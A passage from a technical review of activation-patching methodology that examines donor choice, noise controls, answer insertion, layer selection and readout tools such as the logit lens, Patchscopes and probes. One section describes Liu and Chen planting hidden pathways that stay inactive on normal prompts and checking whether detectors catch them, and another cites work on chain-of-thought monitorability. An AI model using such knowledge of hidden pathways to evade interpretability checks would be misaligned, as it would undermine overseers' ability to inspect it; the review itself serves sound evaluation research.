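The currency and population donors add less evidence against insertion, since Jang and colleagues had trained this model only on capitals and it had no currency to insert. They are more useful for testing whether the list-style request failed because the relation never reached the final position. If that was the cause, a currency donor should have supplied the wrong relation. The model still gave the capital, so it must have taken the relation from the word "Capital" in its own prompt. This is compatible with Agarwal's results, because layer 4 of 24 is earlier, relative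 to the model's depth, than the layers where the donor's relation took effect in Agarwal's main analysis.

### How much of the repair is just the word "is"

The scores at layer 0 are equal because a patch before the first layer only changes the prompt, here from a colon to "is". The request "- Capital of X is" has an accuracy of 0.948 without a patch, so every donor that ends in "is" must also give 0.948.

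The donor with no country, a prompt about the weather, still reached 0.734 at layer 4, so most of the repair there needed only the final "is". By layer 6 it had almost no effect, while the donors that mentioned a country still scored between 0.70 and 0.78. Jang and colleagues conclude that in later layers the useful information persists only when the state carries an entity. But the weather prompt also lacks the phrase "The capital of" or anything like it, so the missing country may not be the only reason for the drop.

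Layer 5 may be the most informative, because the word "is" alone accounts for an accuracy of 0.543 there, while patching in a state from another country's capital gave 0.931. At layer 6, the accuracy gap between patching in the same fact and a different one widened to nearly eight points, which could mean that the donor state had begun to carry something specific to its fact. Pythia-1.4B had almost no gap at layer 6 (0.872 and 0.874).

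Jang and colleagues repaired most of the failing requests with a single vector. They subtracted the average state for "The value of X:" from the average for "The value of X is", using the word "value" so that the difference would contain nothing about capitals. Adding this vector raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921. They added the same vector for all 300 countries, so it can't have specified 300 different capitals. A vector built from birth-year facts worked almost as well, at 0.910.

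They also reversed the patch, putting the state from "- Capital of X:" into "The capital of X is", and accuracy fell from 0.997 to 0.023. This fits the diagnosis but is weaker evidence, because damaging recall is much easier than restoring it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 60.3% of the list-style requests without intervention, a random vector reduced accuracy to zero. The reverse patch also had less effect in that model, lowering accuracy only from 0.999 to 0.550.

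Better support comes from an experiment in which Jang and colleagues intervened only during training. While the model trained on the second set of facts, they shifted the context state towards those of other request forms and left the sentences unchanged. Afterwards, the model answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random shifts. They had not used that request form to construct the shift. Their diagnosis therefore let them predict both which patch would restore recall and how to prevent the failure.

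These results make a strong case for repair without answer insertion, but they leave two gaps. First, Jang and colleagues scored only the recipient's capital, so it isn't clear what the model produced in the 30% of cases where the different-capital donor failed at layer 6. Some of those outputs may have been the donor's capital, although the same-fact donor also failed in 22% of cases. Second, they patched only up to layer 6, well below where Agarwal saw donor answers take over. A patch near the top of the same model might well insert the donor's capital.

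This is also a special kind of failure, because the model saw each fact about eleven times, always in the same wording, and failed when the request ended differently. A model that gets a real fact wrong has usually seen it in many wordings during pretraining, and the fault may lie in the subject's state or in the choice between competing answers. Jang and colleagues say that the context state doesn't explain every recall failure. In their experiment, patching the country's last token had no effect at any layer. A model with a faulty subject state would presumably show the opposite pattern, and a wrong-fact donor could not repair it.

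A successful wrong-fact patch can even count against a diagnosis. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors with the same rule but different tokens as a negative control, which the matched donor has to outperform. If a patch from one of these control donors repairs the model's answer, the repair must come from content that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. That would be evidence against the diagnosis that the model had lost the tokens, and would support the diagnosis that it had lost the rule.

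### Keeping the answer or the computation the same

Another control uses a donor prompt that has the same answer but asks about a different fact. For the error about Thailand, the donor prompt could be a question about which religion Siddhartha Gautama founded. If a state from that run corrects the error as well as a state from a successful run about Thailand, and states from runs with other answers don't correct it, the patch is probably inserting "Buddhism".

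Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, combined such same-answer donors with two other controls. In a same-computation control, the donor and recipient require the same operation but differ in wording or context. In a same-prompt control, the recipient gets its own state back, which should change nothing. Quirke tested attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on tasks such as arithmetic and comparing numbers, with factual recall only as a comparison.

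An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and clock times shows why a repair can mislead. Quirke removed the output of a first-layer attention head, which made the right answers less likely. Restoring the original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 0.82 of this damage, while restoring it where the model produced the answer repaired only 0.06. A natural conclusion is that the head signals to the rest of the model which operation to perform.

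If so, moving the head's state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The patch did raise the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209 (a factor of about 3.4 in probability). But the increase was larger, 1.338 (a factor of about 3.8), in a control where the donor and recipient required the same operation and there was nothing to switch. The patch also raised the scores of answers that were impossible or in the wrong format, so the head seems to carry something much broader than "add". The successful repair had shown only that the model needed the head's output.

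Across the combinations Quirke tested, no head transferred an operation cleanly. A head could still carry one, because the patch may be too weak to override the task in the recipient's prompt. In Quirke's positive controls, a function vector for comparisons raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unspecified, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite.

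As a harder check, Quirke trained three tiny models to add and subtract. Only one developed a compact state that could switch the operation. Intervening on that state raised the success rate from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random vector reached 0.33. However, the state was in the residual stream, whereas Quirke's main experiments patched attention heads. Quirke also ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Wrong-fact patches on factual questions call for the same caution, because the state may have contained the donor's answer even if that answer doesn't appear.

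### Donors chosen to produce the target answer

Some experiments use only donors that share the answer the researcher wants. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on invented biographies, some of which gave two different universities or employers for the same person. They tried to switch a model from one of the two answers to the other. Because a run about the same person could mix both answers, they took attention outputs from a run about someone else who had attended the target university. At the best layer, patching these in switched the answer in 23.5% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 72.6% in Llama-3.2-1B.

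The donor and recipient prompts are about different people, but the donor's answer is also the target answer, so this patch doesn't test the effect of inserting a wrong fact. The most effective layers were all among the last few, where answer insertion is most likely. Pham and colleagues also used donor runs from a second copy of the model, trained without the contradictions. Those runs were about the same person as the recipient prompt, but they too led to the target answer. The results show that late attention outputs can determine which university the model names. The researchers could test whether the patch simply delivers that name by using a donor who attended a third university and checking whether the model names it.

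Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, predicted a specific new answer for each patch. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of facts about made-up names and had it write out each step of a chain of two to six lookups. They then replaced the state at one written step with a state from a run in which that step led to a different name. The list also contained the facts needed to continue from the new name. The model's final answer changed to the one that followed from the new name in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same states at random positions.

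The donor run normally ends in the same predicted answer, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the model completed the remaining steps after the patch. It probably did, because the effect was about as large for chains of six steps as for chains of two, and a state in an early layer is unlikely to hold a result several lookups away. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also used donors from unrelated questions, whose names were not in the recipient's list. The model answered with the inserted name in only 1% to 15% of those cases, so simple copying probably doesn't explain most of the successful patches.

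## Patching from unrelated prompts and from noise

A wrong-fact patch is informative because the researcher knows which answer the donor run would give. A simpler group of controls measures only how often the patched model answers the original question correctly. The researcher keeps the failing run, the layer and the token position fixed and changes only the donor. If a model wrongly names Islam as the main religion of Thailand, the replacement state might come from a correct run on the same question, a correct run on an unrelated question, or a random number generator.

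### What each donor leaves out

A matched donor is a successful run on the same question. Its state may hold the answer, the subject, the relation, or something as general as the need for a short factual answer. Copying it also disturbs the recipient run. Each of the other donors shares only some of these properties.

| Donor | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run on another question | Whatever all the questions have in common | This question's subject and usually its answer |
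| Random noise | The size of the disturbance | All information about any question |
| Zeros | The replacement of the original state | All information, and the usual size |
| Another layer of the matched run | The question, and perhaps the answer | The form that the patched layer normally has |

Noise needs the right size to be a fair test. *RouteVerify* (2026), which patches models as they check steps of reasoning, scales it to the distance between the donor's state h′ and the recipient's state h:

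h_noise = h + ‖h′ − h‖ · g / ‖g‖

Here g is a random direction and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Matching the length of the state itself is a different control. Suppose both states have length 100 and are 20 apart. A random vector of length 100 will be almost perpendicular to h and about 141 away from it, so patching it in disturbs the state about seven times as much as the real patch does.

A single random vector may also have an unusually large or small effect by chance, so *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses 32 random vectors for every real patch.

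If unrelated donors repair the error as often as the matched donor does, the repair doesn't come from the matched answer, because those donors don't contain it. If only the matched donor works, that rules out generic disruption but not answer insertion, which predicts the same result. Under answer insertion, a state that holds "Buddhism" corrects the error about Thailand, while a state that holds "peso" or random numbers does not.

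In a third pattern, patching can work with states from correct runs on other questions but fail with noise. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing a state with one from the same task removes the information that varies across the task and preserves what is constant. The patch may then work by supplying this shared information to the failing run. Jang and colleagues found this pattern with their fictional capitals.

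A matched donor's large advantage over noise and unrelated donors can be weak evidence about what caused the model's errors. At the model's last state, a matched donor is certain to succeed, while noise and donors with other answers correct almost nothing, so the gap is close to 100 percentage points whatever the cause. In the late layers generally, Agarwal found that unrelated donors often overwrote the model's answer, so they had little chance of repairing anything.

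*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) may be a case of this. It tests whether audio models can recall an acoustic environment from earlier in a long conversation. In failed trials with Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy was 0.13 without a patch. It rose to 0.75 when the patched state came from a successful trial with the same environment, but only to 0.17 when the state came from a trial with a different environment, and to 0.22 when it came from another failed trial with the same one. The paper concludes that the improvement is not a generic effect of perturbation, which seems right. But the patch replaced a deep-layer state at the position where the model produces its answer, and the only patches that worked came from trials where the model had just given the answer that the failed trial needed.

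Patching from an unrelated prompt sometimes produces part of the gain. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) moved states between layers within the same prompt, much as back-patching does, to help models combine newly learned facts. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, accuracy was 0.126 without a patch, 0.207 with an irrelevant patch and 0.404 with the real one, so about 29% of the improvement did not depend on the matched state.

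### Correct and false runs of one prompt

Akarlar also tried unrelated donors in the experiment that copied states from correct runs into false runs of the same prompt.

| Donor | False runs corrected | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run of the same prompt | 33.3% | 24 | 18.0–53.3% |
| Correct run of another prompt | 12.5% | 48 | 5.9–24.7% |
| Another false run of the same prompt | 12.5% | 24 | 4.3–31.0% |
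| None (prompt sampled again) | 10.4% | 48 | 4.5–22.2% |

Akarlar concludes that the correction depends on a correct state from the same prompt, not just any correct state or any change. The results fit this conclusion, but the sample is small. The matched donor corrected 8 of 24 runs (eight prompts with three trials each). The p-value for its advantage is 0.025 over resampling and 0.056 over the other prompt's state, which is the comparison that matters here.

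The choice of layer weakens the evidence further. Akarlar places the comparison at layer 20, but in the sweep over all 28 layers, the 33.3% figure comes from layer 24, and patching layer 20 corrected only 20.8% of trials. Two other experiments patched layer 20 at the same step and corrected 29.2% and 12.5%. Together, the three measurements at layer 20 give 15 corrections in 72 trials, or 20.8%, which is not clearly better than 12.5%.

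If the advantage is at layer 24, it could still be due to chance. Suppose the matched donor were no better than an unrelated one and corrected 12.5% of runs at every layer. With 24 independent trials at each of the 28 layers, at least one layer would still reach a correction rate of 33.3% about one time in six. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends a follow-up with at least 100 trials per condition and layers chosen in advance.

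Even if the advantage is real, answer insertion would produce it, because the donor run had already begun its correct continuation. For example, the model continues the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with either "Naypyidaw" or "Yangon". The state at the first token of "Naypyidaw" almost certainly identifies that token, especially in the lowest layers, where its vector has changed little. Patching at layer 0 corrected 25.0% of runs, which tied for the second-best result in the sweep. A false run of the same prompt would supply the beginning of "Yangon", and a correct run of another prompt would supply the beginning of some other answer.

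But most of the prompts were not simple questions of fact. Of the 27 that produced both kinds of continuation, thirteen contained a false premise, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe, and eight asked about things that don't exist. A correct continuation of these prompts rejects the premise, and no single word expresses that rejection. The matched state might hold the opening of the rejection or a more general tendency to object. Patching from a correct run of another false-premise prompt would help distinguish these possibilities, but Akarlar reports only one combined rate for all donors from other prompts.

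Akarlar also patched states from false runs into correct runs, which spoiled 87.5% of the correct runs at the best layer. Akarlar takes the difference between the two directions as a sign that false continuations are more stable than correct ones. But Akarlar tested unrelated donors only on false runs, so much of the damage to correct runs could come from any disturbance to the model.

### Arithmetic answers led astray

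Noise did far better in Tai's (2026) *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*. Tai gave two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters school-level arithmetic problems, along with either a distracting puzzle or a set of wrong examples. Tai kept only problems that a model solved without this misleading material but answered with a wrong final number when it was included, so the success rate without a patch was zero.

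The patch replaced one layer's state at the last token while the model generated the first token of its reply. The matched donor was a run on the same problem without the misleading material. After the patch, the model wrote out its working as usual, and Tai checked the final number.

Tai proves that results from matched donors alone cannot show whether the matched content matters. Suppose two models have the same matched-donor results at every layer, and at one layer the matched donor repairs 45% of errors. Noise at that layer could also repair 45% of errors in one model but none in the other. Any rule based only on the matched-donor results would give the same result for both models, so it would be wrong about one of them. A rule that guesses at random would still be wrong at least half the time in the worst case.

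The proof is simple and concerns possible patterns of results rather than networks that anyone has built. It still rules out a common inference, because a sharp peak at one layer, however high, can't establish that the matched donor's content produced it.

Trying more donors at one place also has limits. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove a related result about two connected parts of a model, A and B. Suppose B copies A, their outputs a and b are both 0 in the ordinary run, and the model's output includes an added term a(b − a). Patching A to 2 makes B recompute to 2, so the term is 2 × (2 − 2) = 0. Patching B to 2 leaves A at 0, so the term is still 0. No single patch can reveal the term, whatever the donor, but patching A to 2 while holding B at 0 does, because the term becomes 2 × (0 − 2) = −4. Such hidden terms may be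 small in practice. When Kadu and colleagues made the missing double patches on a known circuit in GPT-2 small, one head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

Tai's own results vary by setting. The last column gives the percentage-point difference between the matched donor and noise, with a 95% interval.

| Setting | Problems | Matched | Noise | Zeros | Another layer | Matched minus noise |
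|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, puzzle | 100 | 45% | 42.3% | 31% | 50% | +2.7 (−6.7 to +12.0) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, puzzle | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% | −2 (−15 to +11) |
| Llama 3 8B, examples | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% | +18 (+8 to +28) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, examples | 22 | 45.5% | 36–50% | 40.9% | 13.6% | +3.0 (−18.2 to +27.3) |

In the first setting, patching in a state from a successful run, the matched donor, repaired 45% of errors, and patching in random numbers repaired almost as many. Random numbers contain no arithmetic, so the model must have worked out those answers itself after the patch. Presumably the disturbance weakened the misleading text's influence on the opening of the reply, and the model then solved the problem in its usual way. A researcher who had tested only the matched donor might have concluded that its state restored some missing piece of the solution. In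 a smaller test on Qwen with the puzzle, rewording the prompt repaired 50% of errors, compared with 60% for the matched patch.

This route is less available in factual recall because the answer is often the next word, which leaves the model no later steps in which to recover from the noise. That may be why noise repaired none of the list-style requests in the experiment on fictional capitals.

The third setting is the only one where the matched donor clearly beat noise, and noise still achieved about three-quarters of the matched donor's success rate. Tai used a single random seed for the noise and warns that another seed could change the conclusion. In the first setting, three seeds gave results between 40% and 45%. If seeds vary as little in the third setting, a new one is unlikely to remove the 18-point gap, but the result still needs repeating.

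It isn't clear what accounts for those 18 points. The matched state comes from before the model has written any working, so it probably doesn't contain the final number for a problem with several steps. It could contain facts about the problem, or just the normal way to start a solution. Patching in a state from another problem would separate these possibilities, but Tai reports results for that donor only for Qwen with the puzzle. There it repaired 43% of 30 errors, compared with 60% for the matched donor. In a related test, one fixed state repaired 17 of 31 errors across different problems, compared with 19 for matched states, 12 for noise and 5 for zeros. A single state can't hold the answers to all those problems, so most of the matched donor's success in that setting doesn't depend on inserting the answer.

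Tai calls the first two settings "identity-light", meaning that the donor's identity matters little. The label applies only if the interval for matched minus noise stays below 25 points, a margin Tai fixed before the test. This is lenient, since a matched donor could be 20 points better than noise and the setting could still qualify. For Llama with the puzzle, the upper end of the interval is 12 points, so the label would still apply with a 15-point margin but not with a 10-point one.

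### Choosing the site on separate questions

Tai picked the layer for each main test using a first sample of problems, usually 30, then kept it fixed while comparing donors on 100 others. Using separate samples matters because the repair rate fell on the new problems. For Qwen with the puzzle, the matched donor repaired 60% of errors in the sample used to pick the layer, but 47% and 40% in two runs of 100 problems with the layer fixed.

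The layer that scores best in a comparison does so partly by chance, so its score tends to fall on new questions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which compares 1,089 candidate locations in a model, calls this the winner's curse. Its remedies include choosing locations with three prompt templates and scoring them on a fourth, and repeatedly splitting the data in half. It also calculates p-values from its 12 donor–recipient pairs rather than from the 20 questions asked of each, because questions that share a pair aren't independent. The same correction would widen Akarlar's intervals, because Akarlar counts three trials of one prompt as separate evidence.

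The exact best layer is less reproducible than the range of layers that work well. When Tai split the first sample into random halves, the best layer for Llama was the same in both halves 49.3% of the time with the puzzle and never with the examples. But layers that passed a threshold in one half outperformed the remaining layers when tested on the other half, by an average of 17.7 points with the puzzle and 45.1 with the examples.

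Using separate cases to choose and test a site may not remove the problem if the separation is only partial. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a procedure that chooses candidate layers on one set of cases but then picks the best layer and position within each test case. This second choice allows success by chance, as the any-pair rule did for Biran and colleagues. The paper therefore adds a stricter test that chooses the site using only other cases.

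Using separate samples doesn't make the comparison between donors entirely even. If a researcher chooses the layer where the matched donor works best and tests noise there too, the comparison favors the matched donor. The result still holds for that layer, but to claim that noise can't repair the error at all, the researcher would have to search for noise's best layer in the same way.

### Donors that make the answer worse

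An unrelated donor can fail because it lacks what the matched donor supplies, or because it brings in something harmful. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) shows that the harm can be large. Its prompts give a familiar word a temporary meaning, such as "small" meaning "big", and then ask for a synonym of "small". The locally correct answer is "big", but the word's usual meaning favours "tiny". Wang measured how much this conflict reduced the logit of "big" relative to "tiny", compared with a neutral prompt that defined a bland word as "big".

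Wang then copied states from the neutral run into the conflict run at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the question. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this gave average recovery scores between 0.92 and 1.06. When all three states came from the neutral run of a different item, the average scores were between −0.58 and −4.16. For each model, Wang tried 50 random ways of matching each item with another item's states, and none gave a positive average.

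Looking at the two logits separately explains the negative scores. These are the average changes in Gemma-2-2B:

| Donor | Locally correct answer | Familiar wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Different item | −7.95 | −5.81 | −2.14 |

The unrelated donor lowered the wrong answer's score more than the matched donor did, but it lowered the right answer's score even more. A researcher who measured only the wrong answer would have judged the unrelated donor the better repair.

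The reason is probably the state at the new meaning. In the matched patch, both prompts have the word "big" at that position, so the recipient loses nothing. A donor that defines "hot" as "cold" replaces the state for "big" with one for "cold", which removes the answer the prompt had supplied. When Wang swapped only this state and kept the other two matched, recovery fell in all 142 cases. Wang notes that these donors usually contain a different answer word, so the test can't separate the effect of the word itself from the effect of its link to the definition. Separating them would require a donor from another item with the same answer.

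These results rule out the idea that any disturbance at the three positions restores the margin, but they don't measure how much the matched donor helped. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the matched donor scored 0.99 and the unrelated donor scored −4.16, a gap of 5.15. The unpatched run scores 0, so about four-fifths of that gap is harm from the unrelated donor. Serval's back-patching control on weekday questions probably had a milder form of this problem. Comparing each donor with the unpatched run, as well as with the other donors, shows this harm.

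### When the comparison is unfair

Some of the harm comes from poorly aligned token positions. Wang's items share a template, so a state for the new meaning always replaces another state for a new meaning. Two unrelated questions may differ in length and word order, and the last token may be a name in one and a verb in the other. A donor may therefore fail only because its state was patched into the wrong position.

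In Tai's third setting, patching in a state from a different layer of the successful run repaired 12% of errors, while noise repaired 52%. The state came from a run on the right problem, so a lack of relevant information can hardly explain why it did worse than noise. More likely, the later layers processed it incorrectly because it was in a form they don't normally receive, or it contained something that favoured a wrong continuation. With Llama and the puzzle, however, a state from a different layer did slightly better than one from the matching layer.

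Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a state, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts information that makes the model treat its input as a different one, or that conflicts with the rest of the run in a way the model never encountered in training. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zeros at the median component, 17.7% as much as another prompt's state, and 33.0% as much as an average state. Since the constant also contains no information about the prompt, the extra damage from the other replacements must come from spoofing.

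Li and Janson measured damage to working runs, so their percentages don't transfer directly to repairs of failed ones. But they are evidence against treating zeros or another prompt's state as neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about zeros, which are an arbitrary value for the model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see what a replacement value means to a model. They compare pairs of true and false statements and look at one component's activation, a_true and a_false. For a true statement, a replacement value v has the dose

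λ = (2v − a_true − a_false) / (a_true − a_false)

A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 puts it halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 gives it the value for the false statement. Suppose that a_true = 3 and a_false = 1. Setting the component to zero then gives λ = (0 − 4) / 2 = −2, which pushes the activation past its value for the false statement instead of removing the signal. If the two activations were 1 and −1, zero would be neutral. Zeroing can therefore be a much more severe intervention on some components than on others.

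Patching can also produce a state that never occurs in an ordinary run. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. Patching only the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of 1.41r from its centre. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods move states outside their natural range in real models, which does no harm if the later layers ignore the difference. Copying a whole state avoids this problem, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that even a state from a clean run may be incompatible with the rest of a corrupted run.

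Discarding donors that produce unnatural states might solve this problem. Liu and Chen (2026) tested a version of that idea in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

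Distance from natural states did not identify these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. The interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others, so discarding the most distant states would have removed more of the genuine successes than of the planted ones.

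Liu and Chen got better results from a check further along in the model. They limited the later units to the values those units take in ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This detected the planted pathways well when individual units left their normal range (0.82 to 1.00), but not reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions appeared to rely on units outside their normal range. In a restricted search for working directions in Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes on one grammar task depended on such units.

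## Measuring how much of the answer the patched state holds

Swapping donors only indirectly tests what a patch inserts, but a researcher can also examine the donor's state. If a state from a run about Thailand contains nothing that points to Buddhism, copying it can't insert "Buddhism", so a model that gives that answer after the patch must have recalled it from its weights. It is hard to show that a list of several thousand numbers contains nothing that points to the answer. Researchers mostly use the logit lens, Patchscopes and trained probes for this, and each can miss an answer or report one that the state doesn't hold.

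### Ranking the answer with the logit lens

The logit lens gives the rank of the answer's first token. A high rank can mislead, because a state that holds only "a city comes next" raises "Rome", "Paris" and "Madrid" together. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) therefore compared the answer with decoys in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode* (not the paper by Sok and colleagues with the same main title). They counted an answer as readable only if its best score in the middle layers beat those of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question.

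Their paper also reports a mistake that is easy to make. Common software returns the last state already normalised, and an earlier version of the work normalised it again. With this error, the lens matched the model's top token in 16–88% of checks, depending on the model, compared with 96–100% after the correction. Any study can run this check, because the lens must give the model's actual output at the last layer.

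A variant called the tuned lens first converts each layer's state into the form the final matrix normally receives, using a mapping fitted for that layer. This helps in the middle layers, but with either lens the researcher still checks for one particular token, and can miss an answer that the state holds in another language or as a description.

### Patchscopes and the reader's own knowledge

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of the same name that uses the model itself to read recorded states. To test whether a state recorded at "United States" holds the country's largest city, they run the model on the prompt "The largest city in x", replace the state at "x" with the recorded one, and let the model continue.

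On GPT-J, Patchscopes did significantly better than a trained classifier on six of 12 kinds of fact. It scored 51.0% against the classifier's 17.7% for currencies, and 47.8% against 5.0% for company CEOs. However, the comparison favoured Patchscopes. It inserted the state at every layer in turn and counted a success if any attempt produced the answer within 20 tokens, while the classifier made one prediction and, for half of the tasks, had fewer than 40 examples to work with.

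A more basic problem for judging repairs is that the model may write "New York City" either because the state holds the city or because the state holds only "United States" and the remaining layers recall the rest. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information. A Patchscopes reading can therefore have the same ambiguity as the repair it is supposed to explain.

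Another of their prompts reduces this risk. It lists arbitrary tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, so the model repeats what the state holds instead of answering a question about it. From layer 10 up, this prompt predicted the model's next token better than either lens in all four models they tested. Every method did poorly in the first ten layers.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured how much the reader can contribute. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, but no internal state. It averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for Patchscopes and 64% for a reader trained to interpret states. A high score on such questions is therefore not evidence that the states contained the facts.

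Li and colleagues then trained a reading model on invented people whom the inspected model had never encountered, so the inspected model can't have supplied any facts about them. Patchscopes still produced the invented facts 24–50% of the time, depending on the attribute, and the trained reader did so 12–45% of the time. Lucky guesses explain some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, and especially for Patchscopes, which made many attempts.

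The reader's expectations can also hide what a state holds. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, took the state at "broccoli" from a sentence that described it as purple, and the reading model still answered "green". Strong prior associations of this kind reduced the accuracy of readings by 18.84% on average. Their correction runs the reading prompt a second time with the word "broccoli" typed in place of the patched state:

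corrected logit = (1 + α) × patched logit − α × unpatched logit

Suppose the logits for "green" and "purple" are 8 and 7 in the patched run, and 9 and 4 in the unpatched run. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 7 and 10, so "purple" ranks first. The same comparison is useful for factual repairs. If the reader already answers "Buddhism" when the prompt only names Thailand, getting "Buddhism" from the patched state is not evidence that the state held more than the country's identity.

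### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, regardless of what the state holds. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

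They tried this on ELMo, an older language model, with part-of-speech tagging as the real task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task very little but let the probe memorise far more.

A probe can memorise facts from its training data. If that data included Thailand's religion, the probe can output it whenever a state identifies Thailand, even if the state holds nothing about religion. Testing on new subjects prevents this. Ruscio and Thompson trained their probe on 1,500 questions and tested it on 500 others, alongside a control probe trained with random candidates marked as correct. Even on new subjects, a probe might output "Buddhism" from a state that holds only a region, if it has learned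 that countries in South-East Asia are often Buddhist.

Selectivity is disputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on a random control task, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is more useful as a warning about a probe than as a measure of what a state contains.

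### Usable information

A better measurement has to distinguish a state that holds the answer from one that holds only something that determines it. Shannon's definition of information can't do this because it assumes an observer with unlimited computation. The name "Colosseum" determines the city, so a state that holds only the name has as much information about the city as a state that holds "Rome". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare the problem to intercepting encrypted messages, which contain an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

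Their alternative starts from a restricted set V of predictors, for example all linear probes. Let Y be the answer and X the state. The uncertainty that remains once the predictor sees the state is

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any predictor f in V achieves

where f[X](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer. The usable information is the drop in uncertainty compared with seeing no state, written ∅:

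I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The remaining uncertainty about the answer is measured in bits. A predictor that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit left, and one that gives it 1/4 has 2 bits left.

Computation can create usable information, as decryption does, even though it can't create Shannon information. Factual recall should do the same, so as the layers turn "Colosseum" into "Rome", a linear probe should be able to extract more and more information about the city from the state, even when tested on buildings that weren't in its training data.

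The result depends on the choice of predictors, which must be weaker than the layers above the patch, or they will recall the answer just as those layers do. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) study experiments that feed one network's states into the later layers of another. They prove that the change in prediction error measures usable information, with those later layers as the predictor. If donor and recipient states come from the same model and nothing translates between them, the formula reduces to the average gain in the log-probability of the correct answer, or zero if there is no gain. The researcher already knows that gain from the repair itself, so measuring usable information with the later layers would add nothing new.

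### What the donor's state adds

A failed run may already hold part of the answer, so the donor's total is not the whole story. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what one representation adds to another. With D for the donor's state and R for the recipient's, the quantity is

I_V(D → Y | R) = H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | R, D)

The researcher trains one probe on the recipient's state, with zeros in place of the donor's state, and a second probe on both states. The researcher then subtracts the second probe's average loss from the first's.

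Suppose the answer is equally likely to be Madrid, Lisbon, Milan, Barcelona, New Delhi, Manila, Chengdu or Mumbai. With no state, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. From the recipient's state, the probe can work out only the continent, which leaves four cities, or 2 bits. The recipient's state therefore has 1 bit of usable information. Here are three possible donors:

| What the probe can work out from the donor | Bits left, donor alone | Bits left, both states | Donor's total minus recipient's | Added by the donor |
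|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, and whether the city is a capital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether it is a capital, and whether it is on the coast | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The city | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

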